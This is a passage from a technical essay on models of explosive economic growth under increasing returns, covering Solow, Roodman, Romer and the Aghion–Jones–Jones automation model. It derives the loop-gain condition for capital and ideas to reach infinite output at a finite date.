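dk/dt = −(α−1)s

Everything on the right is constant, so the capital-output ratio falls by the same amount every year. It doesn't level off on the way down. It reaches zero, and since K equals k^(−1/(α−1)), capital is infinite at that moment. From a starting value of k₀ the fall takes k₀/((α−1)s) years. Capital's initial growth rate, g, is s/k₀, so the date of the explosion is

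T = 1/((α−1)g)

Until then, capital follows K(t) = K₀(1 − t/T)^(−1/(α−1)), and its growth rate is g/(1 − t/T).

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, derives the same date from the same equation, writing 1 + B instead of α. Outside economics, Smith and Moore's teaching material for the Mathematical Association of America includes the equation as an exercise on populations that grow faster than exponentially.

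Solow gives a more general test in his 1994 essay. If output is some function f(K), adding a small amount of capital dK takes dK/(s f(K)) years. Capital explodes only if these times, added up from today's capital to infinity, have a finite total. The total is finite for every power of K above 1 and infinite if returns are constant or diminishing. A few functions with increasing returns also give an infinite total. One is K(1 + ln K), which produces a path like the one Ord describes, where growth speeds up forever but capital is finite at every date. Solow adds that a growing workforce could only bring the explosion forward, so the result does not depend on holding the number of workers fixed.

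For an economy whose capital initially grows 3 percent a year, the formulas give:

| α | First doubling takes | Each later doubling, compared with the one before | Capital is infinite after (T) | Capital grows 30% a year after (0.9T) | Capital by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 years | 50% as long | 33 years | 30 years | 10 times the start |
| 1.5 | 19.5 years | 71% as long | 67 years | 60 years | 100 times the start |
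| 1.1 | 22.3 years | 93% as long | 333 years | 300 years | 10 billion times the start |

Most of the acceleration comes very late. Halfway to the explosion, growth has only doubled, to 6 percent. Someone living then would have seen a big change, but nothing to suggest that output would become infinite. When nine tenths of the time has passed, 1 − t/T is one tenth, so growth is ten times its initial rate, whatever the exponent.

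### Returns that barely increase

With α = 1.1 and initial growth of 3 percent a year, capital is growing at 3.5 percent a year after 50 years and 4.3 percent after 100 years. After 50 years, the economy has 5.1 times its starting capital, compared with 4.5 times under constant returns. Over almost any forecast horizon, slightly increasing returns are hard to distinguish from constant returns.

Solow's date of about 200 years for an exponent of only 1.05 is so early because his economy starts with capital worth one year of output, so at his saving rate capital grows 10 percent a year from the beginning. He described that capital-output ratio as conservative, but a low ratio brings the date closer. If capital were worth three years of output, which is closer to the ratio in real economies, his formula would give 600 years.

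Solow also anticipated the reply that the explosion might be a million years away and therefore harmless. He wrote that the exponent would then have to be so close to 1 (1.00001 with his numbers) that nobody could discern the difference. This is a good argument against using constant returns to explain why growth should stay steady forever. It is much weaker against using them to forecast the next fifty years, because the growth rate in his example would rise only from 10 to 13 percent over that time.

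The time left before output becomes infinite depends on the product of α − 1 and g, so an α slightly above 1 matters once growth is fast. An economy growing 30 percent a year with α = 1.1 has the same 33 years left as one growing 3 percent with α = 2. If full automation had already made growth very fast, even slightly increasing returns to capital would matter within a few decades.

### Depreciation creates a threshold

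With depreciation back in the model, the equation is again dK/dt = sK^α − δK. Investment and depreciation are equal when capital is

K = (δ/s)^(1/(α−1))

This is the old steady-state formula rearranged, but the economy no longer returns to this level of capital. An economy with less capital invests too little to replace what wears out, because its output per unit of capital is too low. Its capital shrinks toward zero as output per unit of capital falls further. An economy above the threshold grows at an accelerating rate until its output becomes infinite at a finite date.

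In the running example with α = 1.5, the threshold is 0.0625 units of capital, where investment and depreciation both equal 0.00375 units a year. If the economy starts with 0.063 units, capital takes 144 years to double, but only 41 more to become infinite. If it starts with 0.062 units, capital takes 155 years to fall by half, and then shrinks at a rate approaching 6 percent a year. Both economies would look almost stagnant for more than a century.

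Roodman found the same sensitivity in a larger model in which output is invested in technology, capital, population and education, all of which also decay. He ran it twice, with population starting at 1 and the other three inputs sharing a smaller starting value. When that value was 0.03107, decay outpaced investment and the economy sank into a poverty trap. When it was 0.03117, the economy stayed nearly flat for a long time and then exploded around 1800, the date Roodman had chosen the value to match. He notes that, in general, simulation is the only way to tell whether or when such a system will explode. With capital alone, the threshold formula gives the answer in advance.

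The running example starts with capital of 1, sixteen times the threshold. The capital-output ratio follows

k(t) = 4 − 3e^(0.03t)

and reaches zero after ln(4/3)/0.03, or about 9.6 years:

| Year | Capital | Output | Growth rate of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 14.7 | 53% |
| 9 | 203 | 2,900 | 336% |
| 9.5 | 8,700 | 813,000 | 2,200% |

For other starting points and exponents, the date is

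T = ln[s/(s − δk₀)] / ((α−1)δ)

provided the economy starts above the threshold. With α = 1.1 the running example lasts 48 years, and with α = 1.01 it lasts 479.

Depreciation brings the explosion sooner than the earlier table suggests. If two economies both grow 3 percent a year, but one has no depreciation and the other loses 6 percent of its capital to wear annually, the second must be investing an amount equal to 9 percent of its capital stock each year. As output per unit of capital rises, that 9 percent rises in proportion while the depreciation rate stays at 6 percent, so growth accelerates faster than in the first economy. The second economy's output would become infinite after 18 years with α = 2, 37 with α = 1.5 and 183 with α = 1.1, in each case a little over half the time in the table. Even with α = 1.1, its growth would reach 4.9 percent after fifty years. "Barely increasing"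 returns therefore have to mean an exponent closer to 1.01, with which growth would still be only 3.1 percent after fifty years.

Depreciation cannot stop an explosion that is already under way, as long as the same share of capital wears out each year. Depreciation grows in proportion to the capital stock, while the feedback grows more than proportionally, so the feedback dominates once the stock is large enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, makes this point about a model with ideas as well as capital. He had asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for a cleaner proof of a result that he and two co-authors had published with a flawed proof, and the note reproduces its answer.

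### What saving and wars would do

Under diminishing returns, a higher saving rate leads to a higher level of output, and under constant returns to a higher growth rate. Under increasing returns, it brings forward the date at which output becomes infinite. If people in the running example with α = 1.5 saved 48 percent instead of 24, capital would become infinite after 4.5 years instead of 9.6. The threshold would also fall from 0.0625 to 0.0156, so an economy with capital between those two values would grow instead of shrinking towards nothing. Once its capital had passed 0.0625, it could return to the old saving rate and keep growing.

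A war that destroyed half the capital stock would cut the growth rate in the example from 18 percent to 11 percent and delay the explosion by about five years. Until then, the damaged economy would fall further and further behind an undamaged one. The post-war recoveries of Germany and Japan are therefore even harder to reconcile with increasing returns to capital than with constant returns.

### What the infinity means

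Output becomes infinite at a finite date partly because the equation assumes that people turn output into working machines instantly and that those machines start producing immediately. If people in the running example installed new capital only once a year, with α still at 1.5, they would have 23 units after ten years, by which time the original economy has already exploded. Their capital would pass a million units in year 16, whereas with continuous reinvestment the economy goes from a million units to infinity in about three days. With a fixed delay of any length, capital grows at an ever-increasing rate but remains finite in every year.

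The model's prediction that growth accelerates is more robust than its prediction that output becomes infinite. The explosion date is best read as an upper limit on how long the model can apply. Some assumption must fail before then, because of physical and economic limits or because the exponent changes.

Solow wrote that his calculation "should never be taken literally", and he pointed out how odd the result is. In many models, quantities eventually pass any bound, but here capital would "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

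Roodman takes the infinity more seriously, though not literally. He fitted an equation of this type, with random shocks added, to estimates of gross world product going back to 10,000 BCE. The fitted model puts the median date of the explosion at 2047 and the probability that it never happens at about 1 in 10^69. That probability assumes the model is right, so no one should be that confident about the actual world economy, and Roodman isn't. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of the same work published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calls the infinity a "strange corollary" of treating superexponential growth as a good description of history.

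Roodman offers two readings of this result. Output may increase enormously without becoming infinite, with AI as the most plausible cause, or the economy may collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. He also suggests a reading that covers both: the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth have led people to believe. This last reading fits the mathematics best, because an economy with increasing returns and depreciation can either grow explosively or shrink toward zero, and the equation has no stable equilibrium in between.

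### Whether the infinity discredits the model

A sceptic can argue that a theory with an impossible implication must be false, and that nobody should use it to forecast. The Foundation for American Innovation takes a milder view. It points out that output "races off to infinity" once α exceeds 1, and says that economists usually treat such models as toys that shouldn't be taken too literally.

Davidson answers that a model with an impossible implication might never describe growth correctly, or might describe it correctly up to a point and then fail. He prefers the second interpretation for two reasons. First, most successful theories work only within limits. Engineers use Newton's mechanics, which is accurate for objects moving much more slowly than light, even though it goes wrong for faster ones. Second, the failure has an obvious explanation. Once people use a fixed stock of resources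 in the best possible way, reinvesting output can no longer raise output much, and the feedback loop weakens. This limit keeps output finite, but it doesn't imply that growth must stop accelerating at today's level. He adds that some models produce growth above 30 percent a year without ever reaching infinite output, as the economy with steadily improving machines does.

This reply answers the objection as the sceptic states it. The curve becomes impossible only at the very end, and a model can be wrong about the last three days and right about the preceding decades. But the comparison with Newton is too favourable to growth theory. Physicists know where Newton's mechanics stops being accurate and how large the errors are at any speed, while nobody knows at what growth rate or stock of capital an economic model with increasing returns stops working. Davidson's argument shows that the breakdown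 could come late, but gives no reason to expect that it will.

Earlier curves of this kind stopped fitting the data before they reached infinity. The population curve that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted in 1960 reaches infinity in November 2026, but population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, not because they ran out of food or space. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing that the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. By 2020, six years before the curve's date, world population was growing about 1 percent a year, and that rate was falling. Output has also grown more slowly than such curves predict. Davidson reports that models of long-run explosive growth typically imply that the world economy should already be growing about 7 percent a year, but it grew about 3.5 percent a year in the two decades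 before he wrote. He attributes the gap to the same fall in fertility.

It is therefore more useful to ask how far the exponent has to hold, which depends heavily on α. The Foundation for American Innovation's critique includes a version of this point, expressing doubt that returns estimated at today's margins would persist far outside the range of the data. If α were 2, capital would only have to grow tenfold for its growth rate to rise from 3 to 30 percent. Rich countries have accumulated on that scale before, and an exponent that held over the last tenfold increase might well hold over the next. If α were 1.1, the exponent would have to hold while capital grew ten billion times over. For comparison, gross world product in Roodman's data rose a little less than 4,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1953. A forecast that needs a constant exponent over a range millions of times wider than that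 deserves very little confidence, even though its explosion date is three centuries away and it requires nothing physically impossible before then that the α = 2 forecast doesn't also require.

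## Where increasing returns could come from

Ordinary capital is an unlikely source of increasing returns. An owner who opens a second sewing workshop identical to the first, with the same number of workers, only doubles output. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's Nobel-winning work, calls this replication argument a fundamental justification for constant returns to scale. Under constant returns, a capital exponent above 1 isn't sensible, because it would mean that hiring people to run the second workshop reduces output.

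Income shares support the same conclusion. Under competition, the owners of capital receive a share of output equal to α, so if α were 1.2, they would be due 120 percent of output before workers received any wages.

This second argument has a gap because it assumes owners collect everything their capital adds. If other firms get part of the benefit for free, capital's share of income is smaller than its exponent. The exponent could then exceed 1 without total payments exceeding output.

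### Knowledge that leaks to other firms

Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, built a model on this gap. The idea that increasing returns drive growth goes back at least to Adam Smith's pin factory. Alfred Marshall later suggested how it could coexist with competition, by separating gains inside a firm from gains that come to it from the growth of its whole industry. Romer held the population and all physical inputs fixed and let firms accumulate only knowledge. He assumed that:

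- A firm that learns more while other firms stand still gets constant or diminishing returns.
- Firms can't patent everything they learn or keep it secret, so each firm's research also helps the others. When all firms learn more together, each addition to knowledge raises output by more than the last.
- Research has diminishing returns at any given time, and they are so steep that knowledge cannot grow faster than some maximum rate.

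In his examples, a firm's output is h^ν H^η, where h is the firm's own knowledge and H is the knowledge of all firms together (he used other letters). The exponent ν is at most 1, but ν + η is above 1. If ν = 0.8 and η = 0.4, one firm among many that doubles its own knowledge raises its output by 74 percent. If all firms double theirs, output rises by 130 percent, as it would with a capital exponent of 1.2. Because nobody pays for the spillover, the return on each firm's own knowledge is only 80 percent of output, which leaves 20 percent for workers and other inputs. Firms in the model also do too little research, because they ignore its benefits to others.

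Romer noted that h could also stand for knowledge and machines used in fixed proportions, which would give capital in this broad sense an exponent above 1. That would require very large spillovers, though. If the owners of capital earn a third of output, the economy-wide exponent reaches 1 only when each investment benefits other firms twice as much as it benefits its owner. In Kenneth Arrow's earlier model, from 1962, firms learn by installing machines, but Arrow assumed that the spillovers were too weak to stop returns to capital from diminishing, so growth per person dies out unless the population grows.

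Romer claimed that growth rates can rise over time, which is weaker than saying that growth explodes. In one of his examples, the growth rate of output keeps rising towards an upper limit. If knowledge can grow by at most 2 percent a year and the exponents sum to 1.2, that limit is 2.4 percent. He defended the cap on knowledge growth with the example of nuclear fusion. A modest effort over twenty years might produce the knowledge needed for fusion power, but even an enormous effort could not produce it by next year. He also needed the cap because without it, consumption might grow so fast that total welfare over all future years would be infinite, and he could not have identified a best path. This assumption about research keeps output finite in the model. If firms could turn output into knowledge one for one, as savers turn output into capital in Solow's model, the same exponents would send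 output to infinity at a finite date.

As evidence for rising growth, Romer compared output per hour worked in the countries that led the world in productivity. It shrank slightly in the Netherlands between 1700 and 1785, then grew 0.5 percent a year in Britain until 1820 and 1.4 percent from then until 1890, followed by 2.3 percent in the United States until 1979. He also tested output per person in eleven countries for an upward trend in growth, and found one that was significant at the 5 percent level in five of them. The American trend was no longer significant when he started the series in 1870 instead of 1800. American growth per person has stayed near 2 percent a year since about 1870, and Davidson finds no sign that growth at the economic frontier is speeding up. Romer's data therefore show that growth increased during industrialisation, but they are poor evidence that it is still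 increasing.

### Ideas that many people can use at once

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) found a flaw in his earlier model, which treats a firm's own knowledge as something the firm must duplicate along with the factory. A firm that opens a second factory can use the same designs in both. Designs are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of them doesn't limit anyone else's. Machines are rival, and so are skills such as the ability to add, because a person with the skill can only be in one place at a time. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, while copying a blueprint costs next to nothing.

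Romer illustrated the consequences with a maker of computer disk drives. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer wrote 2 trillion, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) A second factory with another 100 workers doubles this to 4 million, with no further design work. If the engineers had spent 20,000 hours, they could have designed a 30-megabyte drive for both factories to make. Doubling the design work, the factories and the workers therefore yields 6 million megabytes, three times the original output.

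As in Solow's model, paying competitive rates for the factories and workers would use up all the revenue and leave nothing for the design. Romer therefore dropped the assumption of perfect competition. A design is nonrival, but a patent, secrecy or copy protection can stop rivals from using it for a while. The inventor can then charge more for the drive than it costs to make and recover the cost of the research.

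Adding the stock of ideas, A, to the Cobb–Douglas function gives

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

where σ is the percentage by which output rises when the idea stock rises by 1 percent. The exponents on capital and labour still sum to 1, as replication requires, and all three together sum to 1 + σ. In the disk-drive example, doubling the design work raises output by half, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.58.

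Romer's argument is much stronger than his 1986 argument because it needs no assumption about the size of spillovers. If ideas are useful and people can reuse them, returns to people, machines and ideas together must be increasing. But the capital exponent can still be one third, so the effect on growth depends on which of these inputs expand when output does.

### Adding up the inputs that output can increase

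The one-input model extends easily to several accumulable inputs. Suppose output is

Y = X₁^a₁ X₂^a₂ X₃^a₃ …

and people invest a constant share of output in each input, so that dXᵢ/dt = sᵢY. All the stocks then gain in fixed proportions to each other. Once these additions are much larger than the starting stocks, each Xᵢ is approximately sᵢZ, where Z is all the output produced so far. Putting this into the production function gives

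dZ/dt = C Z^(a₁+a₂+a₃+…)

where C is a constant. This is the equation for capital without depreciation, with the sum of the exponents in place of α. Growth explodes if the exponents sum to more than 1, settles at a steady rate if they sum to exactly 1, and fades if they sum to less. Only accumulable inputs count towards the sum. Land and any other fixed input go into the constant, C. Depreciation adds a threshold that the economy has to start above, as it did with capital alone. Roodman points out that when a system like this explodes, all its inputs do so at the same moment.

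To show how much depends on which inputs can be accumulated, this example uses illustrative round exponents of 0.3 for capital, 0.5 for people, 0.2 for land and 0.5 for ideas. The exponents for capital, people and land sum to 1 because copying a farm requires all three.

| Inputs that grow with output | Sum of their exponents | Growth from the loop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.3 | fades |
| Capital and people | 0.8 | fades |
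| Capital, people and ideas | 1.3 | explodes |
| Capital and ideas | 0.8 | fades |

The technology is the same in every row of the table. When people are accumulable, ideas only have to make up for the fixed supply of land, so growth explodes if the exponent on ideas is above 0.2. That exponent would have to be above 0.7 when people are not accumulable, because ideas then have to make up for the fixed supply of people as well as land. The table assumes that people can buy ideas with output at a constant price. If research follows its own equation, the condition for explosive growth changes.

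Population can grow without being an accumulable input. If it grows at a constant rate regardless of output, there is no feedback from output to population, and increasing returns to scale can coexist with steady growth. For example, with exponents of 1/3 on capital and 1 on labour, and a population growing 1 percent a year, the formula in Johns Hopkins University's notes gives growth in output per person of 0.5 percent a year.

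### More ideas, more people

For most of history, people were probably accumulable. Roodman explains in his account for Coefficient Giving that until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep ultimately led to more people instead of richer ones. In 1960 the economist Simon Kuznets argued that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. Together, these effects formed a loop in which more people produced more ideas, which raised output and so supported more people. With the exponents in the table, each doubling of the inputs would take 81 percent as long as the one before.

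Around 1880, births in the developed countries stopped rising with income and began to fall. Population growth in the United States dropped from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. This change moves the economy from the third row of the table to the fourth, where the loop alone can't sustain growth. Growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising. Davidson thinks growth has been steady since about 1900 because this rise roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The loop matters for forecasts because AI systems might take the place of the additional people.

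The theory explains both why growth sped up for so long and why it stopped speeding up when it did. That counts in its favour, but less than a successful prediction would, because economists already knew that growth had levelled off by the time they added falling birth rates to these models.

### Kremer's regions and Roodman's curve

In a 1993 study, Michael Kremer looked for evidence of the population loop. If more people produce more ideas, then among regions isolated from each other, those with more people should develop more advanced technology. Davidson reports that Kremer compared five such regions and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 120.

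The comparison doesn't depend on precise estimates of ancient output, but it covers only five regions, and they differed in more than population. Davidson mentions that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which alone might explain why Australians didn't discover farming sooner. A region with better plants and animals could also have supported more people from the beginning. The result fits the loop well but doesn't rule out geography as the cause.

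In his 2020 fit to gross world product, Roodman also estimated that the growth rate rises by 0.55 percent for each 1 percent increase in output, with a standard error of 0.05. Every doubling of the world economy would therefore raise its growth rate by about 46 percent, for instance from 2 percent a year to 2.9. If all inputs accumulated in proportion to output, their exponents would have to sum to about 2.2 to produce this acceleration, well above the 1.58 of the disk-drive example.

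Davidson reports that this fit gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30 percent, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. The median date for infinite output is four years later. Both dates extend a past pattern and are weak evidence of what the present economy is likely to do. The equation contains only gross world product and random shocks, so it leaves out the fact that people stopped having more children as they grew richer. The range also assumes that the equation is right. Even if it is, chance has a large effect on the dates. When the fitted model starts in 10,000 BCE, its median date for infinite output is 1527, but one of twenty simulated histories explodes before 3000 BCE and others have not exploded by the year 5000.

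### Poor data and sudden steps

The ancient figures are weak evidence for a precise curve. The first value in Roodman's series, $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE, is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. The next value is for 5000 BCE, so two rough estimates determine the growth rate for more than 40 percent of the period. Many of the early population figures that scholars use come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The data leave little doubt that growth is much faster now than in antiquity, but they can't show whether it rose smoothly in between.

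Most research on very long-run growth describes a jump in growth. In many of these models the economy can produce in two ways, such as farming and manufacturing, and growth takes off when the second becomes worthwhile. The economist Robin Hanson instead modelled two million years of output as a sum of exponential curves, so growth is steady for long periods and speeds up when a faster curve comes to dominate. Ben Garfinkel has proposed a single slow step up in growth between about 1500 and 1900, which would fit the gradual rise in growth over those centuries as well as increasing returns do.

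Roodman's own checks provide evidence for some kind of break. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a 5 percent chance of output being as high in 1820 as it was. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions from earlier data, and every value since 1990 has been low relative to its predictions. The model underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it in recent decades, whereas the errors of a correct model would be scattered at random.

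Davidson concludes that increasing returns probably played an important part in long-run growth, but that something else also changed around the industrial revolution. That seems the most the record can support. Romer's argument makes increasing returns to people, machines and ideas hard to deny, but the historical data are too poor to show how large they were or how much of the acceleration they caused. Even if growth rose in steps, that would not rule out growth above 30 percent a year. Anyone who argued otherwise would have to explain why growth jumped in the past but will not jump again. Hanson projected the next step from the earlier ones and arrived at an economy that doubles in a matter of days.

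## Capital and ideas that feed each other: the condition for explosion

If people could buy ideas with output at a constant price, growth would explode whenever the exponents on capital and ideas summed to more than 1. But the pace of discovery also depends on how much people already know and how much of the research machines can do, so the model needs a separate equation for ideas. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, connects such an equation to capital accumulation. Better ideas raise output, people save part of the increase as new capital, and more capital in laboratories and data centres produces more ideas. Although capital and ideas each have diminishing returns, this feedback can drive both to infinity at a finite date.

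### The two stocks

The model has a production function and an equation for each stock:

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

dK/dt = sY − δK

dA/dt = K^β A^φ S^λ

The last equation gives the number of new ideas per year, which depends on capital, the existing stock of ideas A, and human research effort S. A 1 percent rise in capital raises the yearly flow of new ideas by β percent, and a 1 percent rise in the idea stock changes it by φ percent. φ is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas. The number of workers and the research effort are constant, so choosing units in which both equal 1 again removes them from the equations.

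K appears in both equations, although the same machine can't be used for production and research at once. This isn't a problem if research uses a constant share of capital, because the share then changes only the equations' constants.

Aghion and his co-authors interpret α and β as degrees of automation, following a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira. In Zeira's model, output is the product of the amounts done of many tasks, each raised to an exponent, and the exponents sum to 1. People do some of the tasks and machines do the rest. If there are ten equally important tasks and machines do six, the exponent on capital is 0.6 and the exponent on labour is 0.4. So α is the share of production tasks that machines do, and β is the share of research tasks that machines do. Research tasks include sequencing genomes, analysing data and solving mathematical problems.

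Either stock would lose momentum if the other stood still. With a fixed idea stock and α below 1, capital settles at a steady state, as in Solow's model. With fixed capital, ideas grow at the rate

K^β / A^(1−φ)

which falls as A rises, provided φ is below 1. If φ is 0, for example, researchers find the same number of new ideas every year, and each year's ideas are a smaller percentage of the stock.

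### A short argument for the condition

Trammell and Korinek give a quick way to find when the two stocks together can explode. Suppose that capital keeps pace with output, so that K is proportional to Y. The production function then makes K proportional to A^σ K^α, and collecting the powers of K gives

K ∝ A^(σ/(1−α))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Substituting this into the growth rate of ideas gives

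growth rate of A ∝ A^(σβ/(1−α) − (1−φ))

Ideas grow faster and faster if the exponent on the right is positive, at a steady rate if it is zero and more and more slowly if it is negative. It is positive when σβ/(1−α) is greater than 1 − φ. Dividing by 1 − φ turns this into a condition on a single number, γ:

γ = [σ/(1−α)] · [β/(1−φ)] > 1

The two brackets describe the two halves of the loop. If the idea stock rises by 1 percent, output at first rises by σ percent. The extra output pays for more capital, which raises output again, until capital and output are both σ/(1−α) percent higher. If capital rises by 1 percent, research speeds up, and ideas grow faster until the idea stock is β/(1−φ) percent higher than it would otherwise have been. So 1 percent more ideas eventually leads to γ percent more ideas. Jones's 2026 note on the model includes an explanation that calls γ the loop gain, an engineering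 term for the factor by which a signal grows on one trip around a feedback circuit.

Trammell and Korinek use different letters for the same model:

| What the letter measures | Here | Trammell and Korinek |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of 1 percent more ideas on output, in percent | σ | always 1 |
| Share of production tasks that machines do | α | α |
| Share of research tasks that machines do | β | ξ |
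| How quickly ideas get harder to find as the stock grows | 1 − φ | β |

In their notation, the condition for explosion is ξ/(1−α) > β. Setting σ to 1 loses no generality, because it only changes how ideas are measured. If the idea stock is defined as A^σ instead of A, then σ becomes 1 and 1 − φ becomes (1−φ)/σ, which leaves γ unchanged. An economy with σ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5 has the same loop gain as one with σ = 1 and φ = 0. Only the ratio σ/(1−φ) matters, so economists can measure the strength of the loop without estimating σ and φ separately.

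The rule about adding up exponents is a special case of this condition. If people buy ideas with output at a constant price, research follows the same function as production, so β equals α and φ equals σ. Then γ is above 1 exactly when α + σ is. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to many research sectors whose discoveries help each other.

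### How automation in production can tip the economy

Take σ = 1 and φ = 0, and let machines do half of the research tasks, so β = 0.5. If machines do a third of the production tasks, the loop gain is

1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

and growth fades. A 1 percent increase in ideas leads to a further 0.75 percent, then 0.56 percent and so on, which adds up to 4 percent. If machines do 60 percent of the production tasks, the loop gain is

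2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25

and growth explodes, because each round adds more than the one before. Nothing about research has changed. Discoveries are as hard to make as before and people still do half of the research, but the economy now turns each discovery into more capital.

With these values of σ and φ, γ is above 1 whenever α + β is above 1. If machines do half of the research, growth becomes explosive when they take over more than half of production. If they do only a third of production, they have to do more than two thirds of the research for growth to become explosive.

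The next table shows how output grows in four economies that differ only in α. In each, β = 0.5 and the idea stock initially grows 2 percent a year. For simplicity, capital does not depreciate and has had time to adjust to the growth of ideas.

| α | γ | Output growth at the start | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 3.1% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
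| 0.5 | 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 8.4% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8% | infinite in year 75 | – | – |

Even above the threshold, an economy can take centuries to explode. With α = 0.6 and no depreciation, output becomes infinite after 450 years, or after about 360 with the 6 percent depreciation of the running example. With α = 0.51 and no depreciation, it takes nearly 5,000 years. Forecasting fast growth this century therefore requires assuming a loop gain well above 1, or some other reason for ideas to grow faster than 2 percent a year initially.

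When γ is below 1, the growth rate falls over time, but output keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek call this growth "power-functional", meaning that output rises like a power of time. With α = 1/3 and depreciation, ideas eventually grow in proportion to the fourth power of time, and capital and output in proportion to the sixth. In Solow's model without technological progress, by contrast, output has a ceiling. With γ below 1, the growth rate can stay constant only if the population grows.

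If α is the share of tasks that machines do, it should have been rising for two centuries, because machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution. Capital's share of income equals α in this model, so it should have risen too, along with the growth rate. Aghion and his co-authors point out that both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. One possible explanation they mention, from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks about as quickly as machines take over old ones. In that case α stays roughly constant, and automation can continue indefinitely without causing explosive growth. At the least, this means we can't measure α by counting the jobs machines have taken over. Capital's share of income is a better guide, and it would nearly double if α rose from 1/3 to 0.6.

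### Automating one side completely

Automation in production can raise the loop gain without limit, because α enters through 1/(1−α). When α goes from 0.9 to 0.95, the remaining human share of production halves and γ doubles. Automation in research can raise γ only until β reaches 1. With α at 1/3, fully automated research gives

γ = 1.5 × σ/(1−φ)

so growth explodes only if σ/(1−φ) is above two thirds. Whether automating research would be enough therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists have to measure.

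Aghion and colleagues also consider an economy in which machines do all the research and none of the production, with σ = 1. They find that output becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is above 0. The loop gain gives the same condition, since it is 1/(1−φ) when α = 0 and β = 1.

If machines do all of the production, α equals 1 and γ is infinite for any β above zero. Growth then explodes however quickly ideas get harder to find, as long as the machines start out productive enough to more than replace themselves. Output becomes infinite in finite time because additional machines also speed up research. Without that link, with β = 0 and a constant number of researchers, the growth rate of output still rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. Output also stays finite in an AK economy whose machines improve at a constant rate.

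In a review of the chapter, Trammell wrote that it implies an explosion whenever machines do all of production and all of research, whatever the values of the other parameters. He thought this could have been the chapter's headline result, but the chapter doesn't quite state it.

In the chapter's model, growth can explode without full automation. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.5, people still do 40 percent of production and half of the research, yet output goes to infinity. This result depends on the Cobb–Douglas form, in which more of one task can fairly easily make up for a shortage of another. If tasks are gross complements, Aghion and his co-authors find that the tasks people still do hold growth back until machines can do them all.

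### The proof by power substitution

The short argument assumes that capital keeps pace with output, which can't be true during an explosion. Capital grows at the rate s(Y/K) − δ, so for growth to keep accelerating, output per unit of capital must keep rising, which means capital falls further behind output. The short argument gives the correct threshold, but proving it requires an argument without this assumption.

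The proof starts with the substitution that solved the Solow model, applied to both stocks:

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ)

Differentiating k gives dk/dt = (1−α)K^(−α) dK/dt. The factor K^(−α) cancels the K^α in the production function. In the same way, A^(−φ) cancels the A^φ in the research equation. The result is

dk/dt = (1−α)s A^σ − (1−α)δk

da/dt = (1−φ)K^β

To finish the substitution, write A^σ as a power of a and K^β as a power of k. Leaving out depreciation for the moment, this gives

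dk/dt = c₁aⁿ, with n = σ/(1−φ)

da/dt = c₂k^m, with m = β/(1−α)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Neither stock now appears in its own equation. The diminishing returns have moved into the exponents n and m, and all that remains is the effect of each stock on the other. Multiplying n by m gives γ.

The next step is to find out how k and a move together. Dividing the equation for k by the equation for a removes time:

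dk/da = c₁aⁿ / (c₂k^m)

Moving every k to one side and every a to the other, and then integrating, gives

c₂k^(m+1)/(m+1) = c₁a^(n+1)/(n+1) + constant

The proof in Jones's note is longer and uses the second derivative of a, but it reaches the same relation. Once the stocks are large, the constant hardly matters, and k is roughly proportional to a^((n+1)/(m+1)). This approximation replaces the assumption that capital keeps pace with output.

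Substituting it into the equation for a leaves an equation with only one stock:

da/dt ≈ C a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

C is another constant. This is the equation for capital alone without depreciation, with η in place of the capital exponent, so growth explodes if η is above 1. That is the case when

mn + m > m + 1

which simplifies to mn > 1, or γ > 1.

In the example, when α is 0.6, m is 1.25, n is 1 and η is 10/9, or about 1.11. When α is 1/3, η is 6/7, or about 0.86. In the first case, the short argument gives an exponent of 1.25 instead of 1.11. If ideas initially grow at 2 percent a year, the explosion would then come after 200 years instead of 450. The short argument overstates the acceleration because in it capital responds fully and at once to every new idea.

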